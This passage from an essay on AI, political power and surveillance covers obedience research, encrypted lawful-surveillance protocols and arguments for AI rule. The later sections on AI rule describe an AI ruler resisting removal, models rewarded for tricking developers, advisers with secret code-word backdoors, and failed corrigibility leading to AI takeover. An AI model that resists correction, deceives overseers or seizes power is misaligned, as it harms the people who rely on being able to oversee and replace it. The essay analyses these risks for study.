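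Hackenberg also had practical reasons for restraint. The crowd was peaceful and much larger than the planners had expected. Soviet troops had put down an East German uprising in 1953, but Mikhail Gorbachev's government gave no sign that it would help this time. The leadership in Berlin was divided, and nine days later Krenz replaced Erich Honecker as its head. A commander who opened fire that evening could not be confident that anyone would support him.

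Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that armies can be disloyal without staging a coup, by declining to put down a popular uprising. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers may have little reason to save the ruler. On his account, a competent army stays loyal only if the protesters are radical enough to threaten everyone at the top. In Leipzig, where nobody staged a coup, the crowd was asking for reform and may not have seemed that radical to the men facing it.

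The security forces in Leipzig held back from shooting demonstrators, but surveillance continued. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had for decades employed tens of thousands of people to watch their fellow citizens, and its officers kept filing reports on the demonstrations that autumn. They may have disliked the work, but few people refused to do it.

### Five hundred officials

Large staffs might restrain a ruler even if refusal is rare. Suppose an order needs 500 officials, each of whom independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing. On average only five would refuse, but the chance that all 500 comply is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. If AI did the work of 490 of them and never refused, the chance that the remaining ten all comply would be 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent.

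The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. In this table, each person or AI copy has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, except that the AI in the second and third rows always obeys.

| Who carries out the order | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|
| 500 officials, all needed, deciding independently | 0.7% |
| 100 officials, all needed, with obedient AI doing the rest | 37% |
| 10 officials, all needed, with obedient AI doing the rest | 90% |
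| 500 officials deciding independently, of whom any 490 will do | 99% |
| 500 copies of one AI model, which all refuse or all obey | 99% |

The fourth row is the most damaging to the many-hands argument. If the ruler can manage without ten of his 500 officials, his chance of success rises from under 1 per cent to about 99 per cent, with no AI involved. Few organisations need all their staff, and a ruler who expects trouble will keep spare staff.

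Officials also watch one another. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how much this can matter, using a crowd of potential rioters, and his reasoning applies equally well to officials. Suppose that one of 500 officials refuses whatever happens, a second refuses if he sees one refusal, a third if he sees two, and so on. All 500 will refuse, one after another. But if the second official also waits for two refusals, only the first will refuse. A slight difference in one official can therefore determine whether the staff stops the ruler.

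Refusals therefore tend to cluster. During the Tunisian revolution of January 2011, a mutiny spread from an elite police unit guarding the Interior Ministry to the other security forces, and the president fled within hours, according to an article on Brewminate (2026). Clustering makes both complete obedience and total collapse more common than they would be if refusals were independent. It also gives a ruler good reason to punish the first refuser quickly and secretly.

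Copies of one AI model are an extreme case, because they share the same training. In the last row of the table, they average five refusals per order, the same as the officials in the first row. But all their refusals fall on one order in a hundred, and the other 99 meet no refusals. The same uniformity would work against the ruler if the developer had trained the model to refuse unlawful orders reliably, because all 500 copies would refuse at once and he would have no waverers to promote.

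Real copies are less uniform than this, because a model's response depends on how the request is worded and on the rest of its context. This variation probably helps the ruler, who can disguise the order's purpose or split it into harmless-looking pieces. A fresh copy won't remember that another copy refused. If he controls the model, he can also test the order on one copy in private beforehand, whereas Yoon could not have asked his soldiers whether they would storm the Assembly without revealing the plan.

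The original calculation applies better to secrets than to orders. A secret is kept only if everyone stays silent, and replacing a leaker does not undo the leak. One contractor, Edward Snowden, exposed the NSA's mass surveillance programmes in 2013. But many other people had known about those programmes for years and kept quiet, so the chance that a given insider leaks must be far below 1 per cent. Even so, an occasional leak may do more to restrain surveillance than an occasional refusal to follow orders.

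### How often people obey

Critics of the many-hands argument can point to a record of people carrying out atrocious orders. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University to give electric shocks to a man whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the first version that Milgram published, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest switch, marked 450 volts. The experimenter had only a grey coat and a firm manner to make them obey, while a ruler can also promote or imprison people.

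Milgram's variations are more informative than that headline result. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers walked out partway through, only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. When the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, about a fifth did. But when the volunteer helped to run the test while somebody else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. The psychologist Gina Perry later found in Milgram's archive that many volunteers had suspected the shocks were fake, so his figures probably overstate how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. That suspicion doesn't explain the differences between the versions as easily.

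The historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) is a history of Reserve Police Battalion 101, whose roughly 500 men were mostly middle-aged policemen from Hamburg. In July 1942, at the Polish village of Józefów, their commander, Wilhelm Trapp, told them to shoot the Jewish women, children and elderly. He was visibly distressed and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen men stepped forward. Others dropped out or hid during the day, and Browning estimates that between 10 and 20 per cent of those assigned to the shooting avoided it. The rest killed about 1,500 people. Browning found no case in which a German was severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

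A dozen men out of 500 is more than 2 per cent, over twice the refusal rate in the calculation. The massacre would have failed if Trapp had needed every man, but he didn't, so he gave the refusers other duties. Browning attributes the others' compliance largely to conformity and deference to authority, while Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, blamed a murderous antisemitism that he thought most Germans shared. If Goldhagen is right, the men needed little persuading, and a large staff does not protect people the staff already hate.

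This evidence rules out the strongest form of the many-hands argument, in which a large staff almost guarantees that somebody will stop an atrocity. It is consistent with a narrower version. People seem most likely to refuse an order when it is sudden and plainly unlawful, when they can see its victims and colleagues refusing it, and when the ruler looks likely to lose. Nearly all of these conditions were present in Seoul, and very few were in Józefów.

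In routine surveillance, an analyst who adds a name to a list usually doesn't see the arrest, much like the volunteer in Milgram's obedience experiments who left the shock switch to somebody else. Replacing analysts with obedient AI would therefore probably remove less restraint than replacing soldiers, although it would remove the occasional leaker.

Expected refusals may restrain rulers more than visible ones do. Rulers who expect their forces to refuse an order have a reason not to give it, and nobody can count the orders they never gave. Before South Korea's President Yoon sent soldiers to the National Assembly, he had to guess how they would treat the people inside, and he seems to have guessed wrong. A more cautious president might not have sent the same soldiers, but he would have had one less reason to hold back if he had machines that he knew would obey.

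## The case for surveillance run by AI under law

AI-run surveillance under human rules would leave the important decisions to people. Officials would still choose what to search for, and a judge could refuse a search. But no analyst could browse the files.

Garfinkel thinks people spend too much effort arguing over how much privacy to give up for how much security, and too little on technology that would provide the same security with less loss of privacy. His model is the sniffer dog, which checks a bag for one thing without anyone opening it. American airports made a similar change to the body scanners they introduced around 2010, which at first showed security staff a detailed image of each passenger's naked body. By 2013 the government had installed software that examined the full-body scan and showed staff only a generic outline with a box over anything suspicious, and it had withdrawn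 the scanners that could not use the software.

Data can be treated the same way through secure multiparty computation, in which several parties jointly calculate a result without seeing each other's data. Garfinkel describes a way to detect tax fraud by comparing one company's record of a purchase with another's record of the sale. The tax office learns only which records disagree. He believes that the Estonian government has used this method.

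Others have reached similar conclusions from different starting points. In *Trusting the Computer in Computer Vision*, Chen, Biglari-Abhari and Wang (2017) argue that designers of camera systems should reconsider which jobs machines should do, partly because human viewers cause many accidental privacy breaches. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario has proposed "Privacy-Protective Surveillance" as an alternative to most counter-terrorism surveillance.

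### The security motive

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most ambitious reason for a free society to examine everybody's records. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white or grey, meaning good or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could make an atomic bomb from things found in a kitchen, and only one person in ten million wanted to use one, there would still be about 800 such people worldwide, and police would need to stop them before the explosion.

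*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Bostrom's claim that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semianarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. In that default condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups, nobody can reliably stop states, and people's motives vary enough that somebody will want to do terrible things.

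One solution is to monitor everyone all the time. In Bostrom's version, AI examines live video and audio, and people check only the material it flags. He treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question and does not recommend building such a system now.

The Forum essay replies that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and even fewer could. It also lists less drastic precautions, such as restricting dangerous materials, tracking who buys them and leaving some research unpublished. These seem clearly better where they work. They would not work against the kitchen bomb, but nobody knows whether anything like it can be invented.

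Christiano has much the same fear but proposes something milder. He would put only certain "heavy" technology under surveillance. A biologist could own a machine that makes DNA, but she could not use it unobserved. Nobody would monitor what she did at home with ordinary objects. Ordinary security often leaves privacy intact too. As Privacy SOS reports, Schneier has pointed out that fences, door locks and burglar alarms do so because they protect people without needing to know who anybody is.

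Christiano's approach of monitoring things depends on dangerous projects needing something rare. If they do, it provides most of the safety with a small part of the intrusion. If someone can carry out a dangerous project in an ordinary kitchen, his approach would require monitoring kitchens and would differ little from Bostrom's.

### A search of three phone masts

Researchers have worked out in detail a more modest use for machine inspection, in police investigations. The FBI once hunted a group of bank robbers known as the High Country Bandits by collecting records from phone masts near three banks, covering the times of the robberies. The records included about 150,000 phones. Only one had been near all three banks, and it belonged to one of the robbers. The FBI had also obtained the numbers of everyone else in the records, and those people had no procedure for finding out whether it kept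 or shared their data.

Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, describe how investigators can find one phone without learning anyone else's number. They start from the legal principle that any process using private information about people who are not suspects must be public and unclassified. Investigators may keep the details of a case secret, but not the method.

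Their method needs several agencies that can act only together. Suppose these are the police, a court and an independent oversight body.

1. A store holds the phone records in encrypted form, and reading them requires the keys of all three agencies. The encryption, called ElGamal, mixes in random numbers, so two records of the same phone look different.
2. The agencies agree on the search, which here is for any phone near all three banks at the relevant times.
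3. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of ElGamal and adds a layer of Pohlig–Hellman encryption, using a temporary key. Pohlig–Hellman has no randomness, so it always turns the same phone number into the same code.
4. After the last agency has finished, the agencies compare the codes on the three lists.
5. If the number of matches looks reasonable, all three agencies use their temporary keys to decrypt the matching codes. If there are far too many matches, any one of them can delete its key, and nobody learns any of the numbers.

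A small example shows why the third step works. In this toy version of Pohlig–Hellman, an agency with key *k* replaces a phone number *m* with the remainder when *m*^*k* is divided by 23. If the agencies' keys are 3, 5 and 7, phone number 3 becomes 4, then 12, then 16. The agencies can go in any order, because raising a number to the power 3 and then 5 gives the same answer as 5 and then 3. Each key has a partner that reverses it. The partner of key 3 is 4, so raising the encrypted number 4 to the power 4 and dividing by 23 leaves a remainder of 3, the number the police started with. Anyone could break this version in minutes. Real systems divide by a number hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find the keys.

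| Mast | Phones nearby | Codes that the agencies compare |
|---|---|---|
| North bank | 3, 4, 12 | 16, 2, 9 |
| East bank | 3, 4, 13 | 16, 2, 6 |
| South bank | 3, 18 | 16, 8 |

The agencies never see the middle column. Code 16 is on all three lists, so they decrypt it and learn that phone 3 was at every robbery. Code 2 is on two lists and might belong to a delivery driver. The agencies learn that some phone was near two of the banks, but not which phone it was.

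In a test with 150,000 records, the search took three servers 10.5 minutes, compared with 116.2 minutes for an earlier version. Even the earlier version would have been fast enough for an investigation that took days.

Segal and colleagues also designed a search for a suspect's direct and indirect contacts. If everyone phones 30 others, a search three steps out from one suspect reaches about 27,000 people. A warrant for this search specifies the suspect's number, the maximum number of steps and a limit on how many contacts an intermediate phone may have. Without the limit on contacts, a suspect who phoned a pizza shop would be two steps from everyone else who had recently phoned it. The agencies get only an encrypted list, which they can compare with others, such as the lists from the masts. On data from a Slovak social network, a search that returned 27,338 encrypted records took less than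 two minutes.

### Abuses that the design stops and allows

The protocol would stop most of the private abuse by staff that logs and training have failed to stop. An NSA employee who wanted to look up his girlfriend would need the court and the oversight body to help him. A corrupt clerk at any one agency could not read the files, so he would have nothing to sell. The agencies could also count one another's searches. In the contact search, each phone company keeps a list of the customer numbers it sent, so some evidence of what the government did stays outside the government.

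The phone companies still have the original records in readable form, so a clerk at one of them could sell a customer's call history as easily as before. The design also assumes that agencies follow the steps even if they are curious about the data. If all of them collude, they can read everything. An official might also tamper with the phone companies' data to incriminate someone, a problem that Segal and colleagues leave for later work.

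A bad search that every agency approves is more worrying. If the police chose masts near three opposition rallies instead of three banks, the protocol would take about ten minutes to identify the people who attended all three rallies, while protecting the privacy of passers-by. An honest oversight body could refuse to take part, but the three agencies are not truly independent if the president appoints all their heads.

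Governments may also see no reason to adopt such a protocol. Techdirt's *Algorithm Might Protect Non-Targets Caught In Surveillance* (2016) made this objection to a related algorithm by the computer scientist Michael Kearns. American police already raid homes on flimsy evidence, so they seem unlikely to change an investigation because software warns them about a bystander's privacy. This is a good reason not to leave the choice to the police. A law could require the encrypted method, but the legislature would have to care more about bystanders than the police do.

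### If no person looks

Software has read most people's email, if only to filter out spam, and few of them feel spied on. The American judge Richard Posner defended this intuition in The Washington Post in 2005. He wrote that a computer does not invade privacy by sifting data, because it is not a sentient being, and that the sifting keeps most of the data away from intelligence officers.

The US Supreme Court has taken a similar view of drug dogs. In *United States v. Place* (1983), it reasoned that a sniff by a trained dog was not a "search" under the constitution, because it revealed only whether a bag contained contraband. When the Court extended this reasoning to cars in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), Justice David Souter dissented. He called the infallible dog a legal fiction and cited tests in which dogs gave false alarms between 12.5 and 60 per cent of the time, an error rate that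 would lead officers who trusted the dogs to search many innocent people's bags.

Posner's argument seems to leave out part of what people want from privacy, even if the software is perfectly accurate. Suppose it reads a woman's messages, classes her as a risk and stops her from boarding a train. It would be little comfort to her that no official had learned anything about her. She might even prefer a human reader, who could at least explain the decision.

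AI can also answer questions that no dog could. A handler can't make a bomb dog search for love letters, but an official can change what a general-purpose AI system looks for by typing a new question. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, a 2026 post on how AI changes what people can expect to keep private, gives the example of software that infers sexual orientation from photographs. Someone could unknowingly reveal a secret in a picture that looks innocuous to every human who sees it.

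People may change their behaviour just because they know software is watching. The Forum essay on Bostrom draws on the legal scholar Neil Richards, who argues that people need some freedom from observation to develop unpopular ideas, and that surveillance pushes them towards "the mainstream and the boring". Penney's 2016 study offers some evidence for this. It found that traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Snowden's revelations in June 2013, though NSA analysts can have personally looked at hardly any of those readers. Other events may have contributed to the fall, and a few dozen articles are limited evidence for conclusions about free thought, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that surveillance matters only when a person looks at the data.

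Machine inspection probably invades people's privacy much less than human inspection, as long as the software can answer only a narrow question and nobody keeps the data in readable form afterwards. The phone-mast search nearly meets both conditions, but a chatbot with access to everyone's messages meets neither.

### Who can change the rule

A narrow question protects people only while it stays narrow. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, made this point about the NSA's databases in an interview with the technology writer Malik. He warned that a future government would inherit them and that the public might then be in a predicament it could not escape.

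Even the question of who should set the limits is unsettled. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute, partly because Anthropic would not let the government use its model Claude for domestic surveillance of US citizens. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) cites reporting in The Atlantic that the Pentagon wanted Claude to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and search queries. The disputed limit was a condition in a supplier's contract. A company can drop such a condition under pressure, and a government can look for another supplier.

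In *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, Ferguson (2022) proposes a more demanding standard, under which lawmakers assume that officials will abuse any surveillance power and design constraints on that assumption. He wants overlapping institutions with real authority over the system and rights that individuals can enforce. For the phone-mast search, this would mean giving one key to a body that the president cannot appoint or dismiss, and letting people sue over an unlawful search.

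Encryption can strengthen such rules a little. If the court destroys its key each year and the phone companies delete their own copies, a new government cannot read the previous year's records, even if it changes the law. A ruler with enough votes can still abolish the court's role for future records, but he would have to do it publicly, whereas under the FBI's old method a change in what agents did with the numbers could have gone unnoticed.

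Secret rules are harder to police. Garfinkel describes work by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll using zero-knowledge proofs, a technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing why. An agency could show the public that it was still applying the rule their representatives had approved, while keeping the details from plotters. This would expose a mayor who changed the rule overnight, but it would not help if the approved rule was bad.

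Trask's design raises a similar difficulty, since it hides the neural network as well as the data. *Privacy-preserving Surveillance Methods using Homomorphic Encryption* (Bowditch, Abramson and colleagues, 2020) considers an agency that wants to find messages supporting the Islamic State without collecting everyone's messages or letting anyone work out what the software looks for. As with any secret rule, the senders could not tell whether the software also looked for criticism of the president. Someone independent has to examine the model before the agency encrypts it, then check that the agency uses that same model.

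### Laws that people needed to break

Schneier and Penney object that automatic enforcement would catch the people whose lawbreaking helps to change bad laws. This objection applies even to a system with honest staff, perfect accuracy and rules that nobody ever changes. Their essay *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) describes a middle stage in such change, when same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana had become morally acceptable but were still illegal. In an earlier version, which Joe Huffman's blog reproduces in *Quote of the day* (2016), Schneier wrote that the process takes decades and "can't happen without lawbreaking".

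The history of American sodomy laws supports him. In 1960 sex between men was a crime in every state. Gay couples lived together anyway, and some of their neighbours, relatives and colleagues saw that it did no harm. Illinois's repeal of its law took effect in 1962, other states followed, and the Supreme Court struck down the remaining laws in 2003. If software had reported every couple to the police in 1960, far fewer couples would have lived together where others could see them.

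The argument is weaker for other kinds of lawbreaking. The black students who sat down at whites-only lunch counters in the same year wanted to be seen and expected to be arrested. Their arrests helped the cause, so perfect enforcement might not have hurt it much. Societies can also learn from places with different laws. The Netherlands has tolerated the sale of cannabis since the 1970s, and Americans could have studied the results without breaking the law. But somebody has to try a change first, and people are usually more easily persuaded by a neighbour than by evidence from another country.

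The best reply is that surveillance under law need not enforce every law. Garfinkel's dog, trained to find explosives, will walk straight past a bag of marijuana. A legislature could restrict software in the same way, for example to finding bombs and engineered diseases. By contrast, Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement* imagines an America in which government AI listens to every home and nobody has robbed a bank or even jaywalked for months.

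Congress tried something similar in its 1968 wiretapping law, which allowed federal investigators to tap phones only for offences on a list. It has lengthened the list many times since. A bigger problem for the reply is that dealing in marijuana was on the list from the beginning, because lawmakers then considered it a serious crime. A society that is wrong about morality will tend to put its mistakes on the list. It would be safer to limit searches to preparations for mass killing, which no plausible change in morals will make acceptable.

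Governments would be tempted to go beyond even that limit. The Forum essay notes that once a government has paid for the equipment, looking for one more offence costs little, and that Bostrom himself thinks ubiquitous surveillance could be worthwhile for ordinary crime. Cameras that can identify murderers can also identify debtors, as in Schneier and Penney's account of Lao Duan, a Chinese man who lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, a surveillance system recognised him at a busy junction and displayed his face, name and identity number on a large electronic billboard, with a message calling him untrustworthy.

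A narrow search might also have a smaller chilling effect on lawful behaviour. Penney thinks chilling effects come partly from uncertainty, as well as from surveillance itself, personalisation and authority. People who believed that the software looked only for bombs would have less reason to worry about what they read or whom they met, but people who already distrust the government are the least likely to believe it. Schneier and Penney would rather ban facial recognition and restrict how much data anyone may collect. Their approach protects dissent better but gives up some of the security that Bostrom and Christiano care about.

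### Watching the officials

AI could also monitor officials. The writer David Brin argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that cameras would spread regardless of the law, so the public should insist on being able to watch the authorities in return. AI could examine every database search, arrest and government contract, and send the suspicious ones to an inspector outside the agency. Flock's tool for spotting misuse by police is a limited example, though its alerts go to the officer's own agency. The case for inspecting officials' work is much stronger than the case for inspecting residents' messages, because officials have chosen their jobs and exercise power over other people.

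The novelist Peter Watts doubts that this would restrain the people who matter most. In *Liquid Surveillance*, he grants for the sake of argument that phone cameras might stop police from assaulting people in the street, but writes that elsewhere "the glass in the windows is all one-way". AI monitoring would have the same problem unless the law let it cover the top of the government, since a mayor who welcomes software that checks his clerks for bribery may object when it checks his own office.

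Monitoring officials could also weaken their ability to restrain rulers. Software that read all their messages to look for bribes would also find their messages to journalists. A narrower system that checked database searches and payments but not conversations would catch most stalkers and many sellers of data. It might still flag someone like Snowden, who had to copy files before leaking them. The outcome would then depend largely on who received the alert, because an independent inspector might investigate the programme described in the files, while the official's superiors would be more likely to investigate the official.

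## The case for letting AI govern

Encrypted searches and independent inspectors limit what officials can do but leave people in charge, whereas AI rule would put an AI system in charge. Few people have argued for a complete handover, so the case for it has to draw partly on writers who would stop well short of that.

### Rulers without human motives

Human rulers do much of their harm for reasons that an AI system need not share. A president may loot the treasury out of greed, jail a critic out of spite or put his son-in-law in charge of the army. An AI ruler would have no relatives to promote and no use for luxuries, and its developers would have no reason to make it resent insults.

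Fear of overthrow may do more damage than greed or spite. A dictator who expects his successor to kill him has good reason to spy on his rivals and to prefer loyal generals to able ones. Much of a surveillance state exists to protect its rulers. An AI ruler indifferent to losing office could do without most of it and limit its monitoring to crimes against the public. That is roughly the hope behind Tegmark's "benevolent dictator".

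But an AI system can lack greed and still resist removal. If it aims to reduce child mortality and expects any successor to do worse, staying in office serves that aim. Davidson accepts that even the well-behaved AI systems of early 2025 cared about things, such as human welfare, that could give them reasons to seek power. Even without disliking its opponents, an AI ruler with such reasons might watch them as closely as any dictator does.

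Supporters can also argue that an AI ruler would be easier to vet than a human one. Voters see a candidate in a few debates and some advertisements, while testers could put copies of an AI system through thousands of simulated famines, riots and attempted bribes before anybody gave it power. This would be an advantage only if the system behaved in office as it did in the tests, which is hard to establish in advance.

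### Human and AI takeovers

Davidson compares human and AI rulers in some detail by asking whether it would be worse for a person to use AI to take over the world or for AI to take over on its own account. He leans towards thinking that the human takeover would be worse. He published the comparison in January 2025 as a rough research note, revised it that May, and warns that he is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

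Davidson's argument starts with how models are trained, which he thinks explains why the models of the time seemed nicer, more patient and more honest than people usually are. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people also learn that they can benefit from bad behaviour when nobody is watching. Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people judge helpful, harmless and honest. They don't set out to reward selfishness, and they can monitor a model far more closely than a parent can monitor a child, sometimes including its reasoning.

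The obvious weakness is that this training rewards models for appearing nice, whether or not they are. Davidson concedes that developers may increasingly reward highly capable systems for tricking them into thinking that work is better than it is. He also expects that as developers run out of internet text, they will train systems more on tasks such as programming, where automatic scoring rewards results regardless of kindness. A system might then acquire drives such as a dislike of falling behind schedule. If it took over, it could use the world's resources efficiently for something that people would consider almost worthless. Davidson still expects some concern for people to survive, provided that developers keep training for it. But his evidence came from chatbots, and the conduct of AI agents in 2026 has been less reassuring.

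Davidson expects systems that deal with people, such as those in counselling or education, to get more training in kindness than systems that work in logistics or engineering. It is unclear which group an AI ruler would resemble, because governments both support bereaved people and schedule trains. Developers could deliberately change how much of this training a system gets. Davidson suggests training a programming system inside a simulated company, where it has colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how it treats them.

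People willing to seize power for themselves are more likely than average to have what psychologists call "dark triad" traits, namely narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. Some would be vengeful or sadistic. An AI system with strange aims might neglect people or push them aside, but it would have little reason to torture them for pleasure. Davidson notes, however, that people often behave badly to get ahead, so a dictator who had already won might treat people better. But Stalin had defeated his main rivals by about 1930 and killed far more people afterwards, though he may never have felt secure.

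Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. An AI system able to take over the world would have to be extremely capable, so it should be less likely than a human dictator to make a catastrophic mistake, such as mishandling a threat from a rival power. But he concedes that a human who followed AI advice could handle such problems equally well. Competence is therefore only a weak reason to let AI systems govern if humans can get good advice from them.

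### Which AIs and which people would seize power

Even if AI systems have better values than people on average, the ones that seize power could be worse than the people who do. Whether this happens depends on how much values vary.

Suppose we could score everyone's values on a scale where higher is better. All the numbers here are invented. Human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of people fall between −1 and 1. AI scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Their spread is wider because people know much less about what values future systems will have. Only those who score below −1 seize power.

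The cutoff lies one standard deviation below the mean in both cases, so about 16 per cent of people and 16 per cent of AI systems fall below it. On a bell curve, the members of that bottom group average about 1.525 standard deviations below the mean. The calculation is then short:

- Human seizers average 0 − (1.525 × 1), or about −1.5.
- AI seizers average 1 − (1.525 × 2), or about −2.05.

The average AI system scores one point better than the average person, but the average AI that seizes power scores about half a point worse than the average human who does, because AI scores are so widely spread. If AI scores had a standard deviation of 1, only about 2 per cent of systems would seize power, and they would average about −1.4, slightly better than the humans who seize power.

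Davidson drew a graph with the same pattern but then decided it was not quite the right way to think about the problem. He now believes that willingness to seize power depends mostly on respect for limits, such as the law and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on ultimate values. A selfish person who strongly respects the law may therefore be less likely to stage a coup than someone who has admirable plans for humanity but little respect for the law. For AI systems, this respect includes corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct them or shut them down. An AI takeover would show that training for corrigibility had failed, but it would be weaker evidence that training for good values had failed too.

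The invented numbers can include this correction if every person and every AI system gets a second score, for respect for limits, and the 16 per cent with the least respect seize power. The result then depends on the correlation between the two scores. If it is 0, respect for limits doesn't help predict values, and as it rises to 1 the two scores come to match completely, which gives the original result.

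| Correlation between values and respect for limits | Average values of human seizers | Average values of AI seizers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.46 | 0.09 |
| 0.66 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −2.05 |

AI seizers score higher on average than human seizers whenever the correlation is below about 0.66. The correlation could also differ between people and AI systems. It might be 0.8 for people if dark triad traits drive most human coups, and 0.3 for AI systems if corrigibility and good values are mostly separate problems for developers. Human seizers would then average −1.2 and AI seizers slightly above 0. But if a single careless training process tends to damage both corrigibility and values, the AI correlation would be close to 1. Nobody has measured either correlation, so Davidson's conclusion rests largely on his judgement about why training fails.

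### Appointing an AI ruler

An AI usurper could be much better than a human one and still much worse than an elected government, so Davidson's comparison doesn't by itself support AI rule.

Unlike a usurper, an AI system that a legislature lawfully put in charge would not have been selected for its contempt for limits, so its higher average score would count in its favour. But the spread of possible scores would still be wide. With the original numbers, an AI system has about a 2.3 per cent chance of being a terrible ruler, one who scores below −3, compared with 0.13 per cent for a randomly chosen person. Voters can also replace a terrible president after a few years, but may get only one chance to choose an AI ruler with final authority.

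Supporters could reply that testing would narrow the spread of AI scores. If it reduced the standard deviation from 2 to 1, the chance of a score below −3 would fall to about 3 in 100,000, far lower than for a person. The case for AI rule therefore depends heavily on how well people could determine an AI system's values before giving it power. If they could do that reliably, they could also trust its advice, and it becomes less clear why they would need to give it power.

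### Advice instead of authority

Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, described this weaker option in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. People would still make the decisions, but AI would give them much better advice. Governing consists largely of mental work, such as forecasting, reading reports and judging what other people intend, and he expects AI systems to become very good at it.

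His main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which he says did more than $10 trillion of damage. Local officials in Wuhan may have played down the first cases to protect their careers. An AI adviser could have told them what the country as a whole needed, and they could have cited its advice if their superiors later blamed them. The superiors could have used their own AI systems to read hospital reports and forecast how much an uncontrolled outbreak would harm the country and the party. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control botched its own test for the virus while preventing others from testing. A president with a trusted adviser could have learned quickly that this was a disaster and that it threatened his re-election.

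The right decisions are easy to list after a pandemic. Shulman argues, however, that people who understood vaccines well already believed in 2020 that developers could produce them much faster than before, and that politicians had no reliable way to identify those people. This seems plausible for vaccines, but it is less clear that AI could do as well on questions where the experts themselves did not know the answers.

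Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, raised a different objection, that politics is about power as well as knowledge. An opposition party could ask its own adviser how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman replied that such sabotage benefits the party only when voters blame the wrong people, and that voters could ask AI systems who was responsible. He thinks the political effect could be enormous if even 5 per cent of voters took the answers seriously and switched their votes accordingly.

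Countries without free elections lack that safeguard. An adviser that helps a dictator learn of an epidemic sooner could also help him detect a strike. Honest advice eases a ruler's principal–agent problem whatever his aims, so it benefits people most where they can already remove him.

Advice is also useless if nobody can tell whether it is honest. An AI system might recommend regulations that favor the company that built it, or behave normally until somebody enters a secret code word. Shulman suggests that rival parties build or audit their own systems. If systems from left and right gave the same answer, a voter with no technical knowledge would have some reason to believe it, just as people can take reassurance from scientists of every religion agreeing about the age of the dinosaurs. A party with a weaker AI system could use it to cross-examine a stronger one, since checking an argument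 is often easier than finding it. Shulman thinks trust will be hardest to establish early on, when one company or country is ahead and doesn't want to let others inspect its system.

People may not want honest advice, either. Many prefer news that flatters their side. Shulman worries that a regime could choose advisers that raise its officials' loyalty scores, and that its future leaders would come to believe their own propaganda as a result. His best guess is still that AI will greatly improve public understanding.

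AI that only advises politicians may end up ruling in practice. Shulman wants politicians to look bad if they reject advice that everybody knows is the best available. That would be useful when a minister is about to bungle a vaccine purchase, but if rejecting advice always ended her career, her formal right to decide would mean little. One protection is that forecasts don't settle what to value. An AI system might predict that closing schools for a month would save 2,000 lives, but somebody would still have to decide whether that was worth a month of lost lessons. Shulman thinks AI could help with these value judgments too, because moral disputes often involve factual mistakes, such as the belief that God had appointed the king.

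### Public trust in AI and in politicians

Surveys suggest that the public is much closer to Shulman's position than to AI rule, although some headlines give the opposite impression. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which summarises online surveys of more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, reports that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives. That figure apparently combines answers to two questions. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, 58 per cent of participants in one 2025 round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so. Some of the 58 per cent may have trusted elected officials just as much. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* combines three rounds from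 that year and puts the share who trusted their chatbot at 50 per cent.

Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) calls the contrast between chatbots and officials "a bit of an apples-to-oranges comparison". A chatbot that helps a man appeal his tax bill acts in his interests, and it never has to raise his taxes to pay for someone else's hospital. Politicians also set a low standard for trust. Across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, 40 per cent of people report high or moderately high trust in their national government, and 43 per cent report low or no trust.

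More relevantly, the project has also asked whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. In several rounds, between 36 and 38 per cent have agreed. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported an older survey in which a quarter of Europeans said they would prefer AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians. The samples and wording differ too much to show a trend.

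People are much less favourable to AI when researchers ask who should have the final say. The Collective Intelligence Project asked this about community decisions in its ninth round of surveys, and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covered decisions about individuals. YouGov (2026) asked about ethical judgement, and Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reported a British poll on AI in the public sector.

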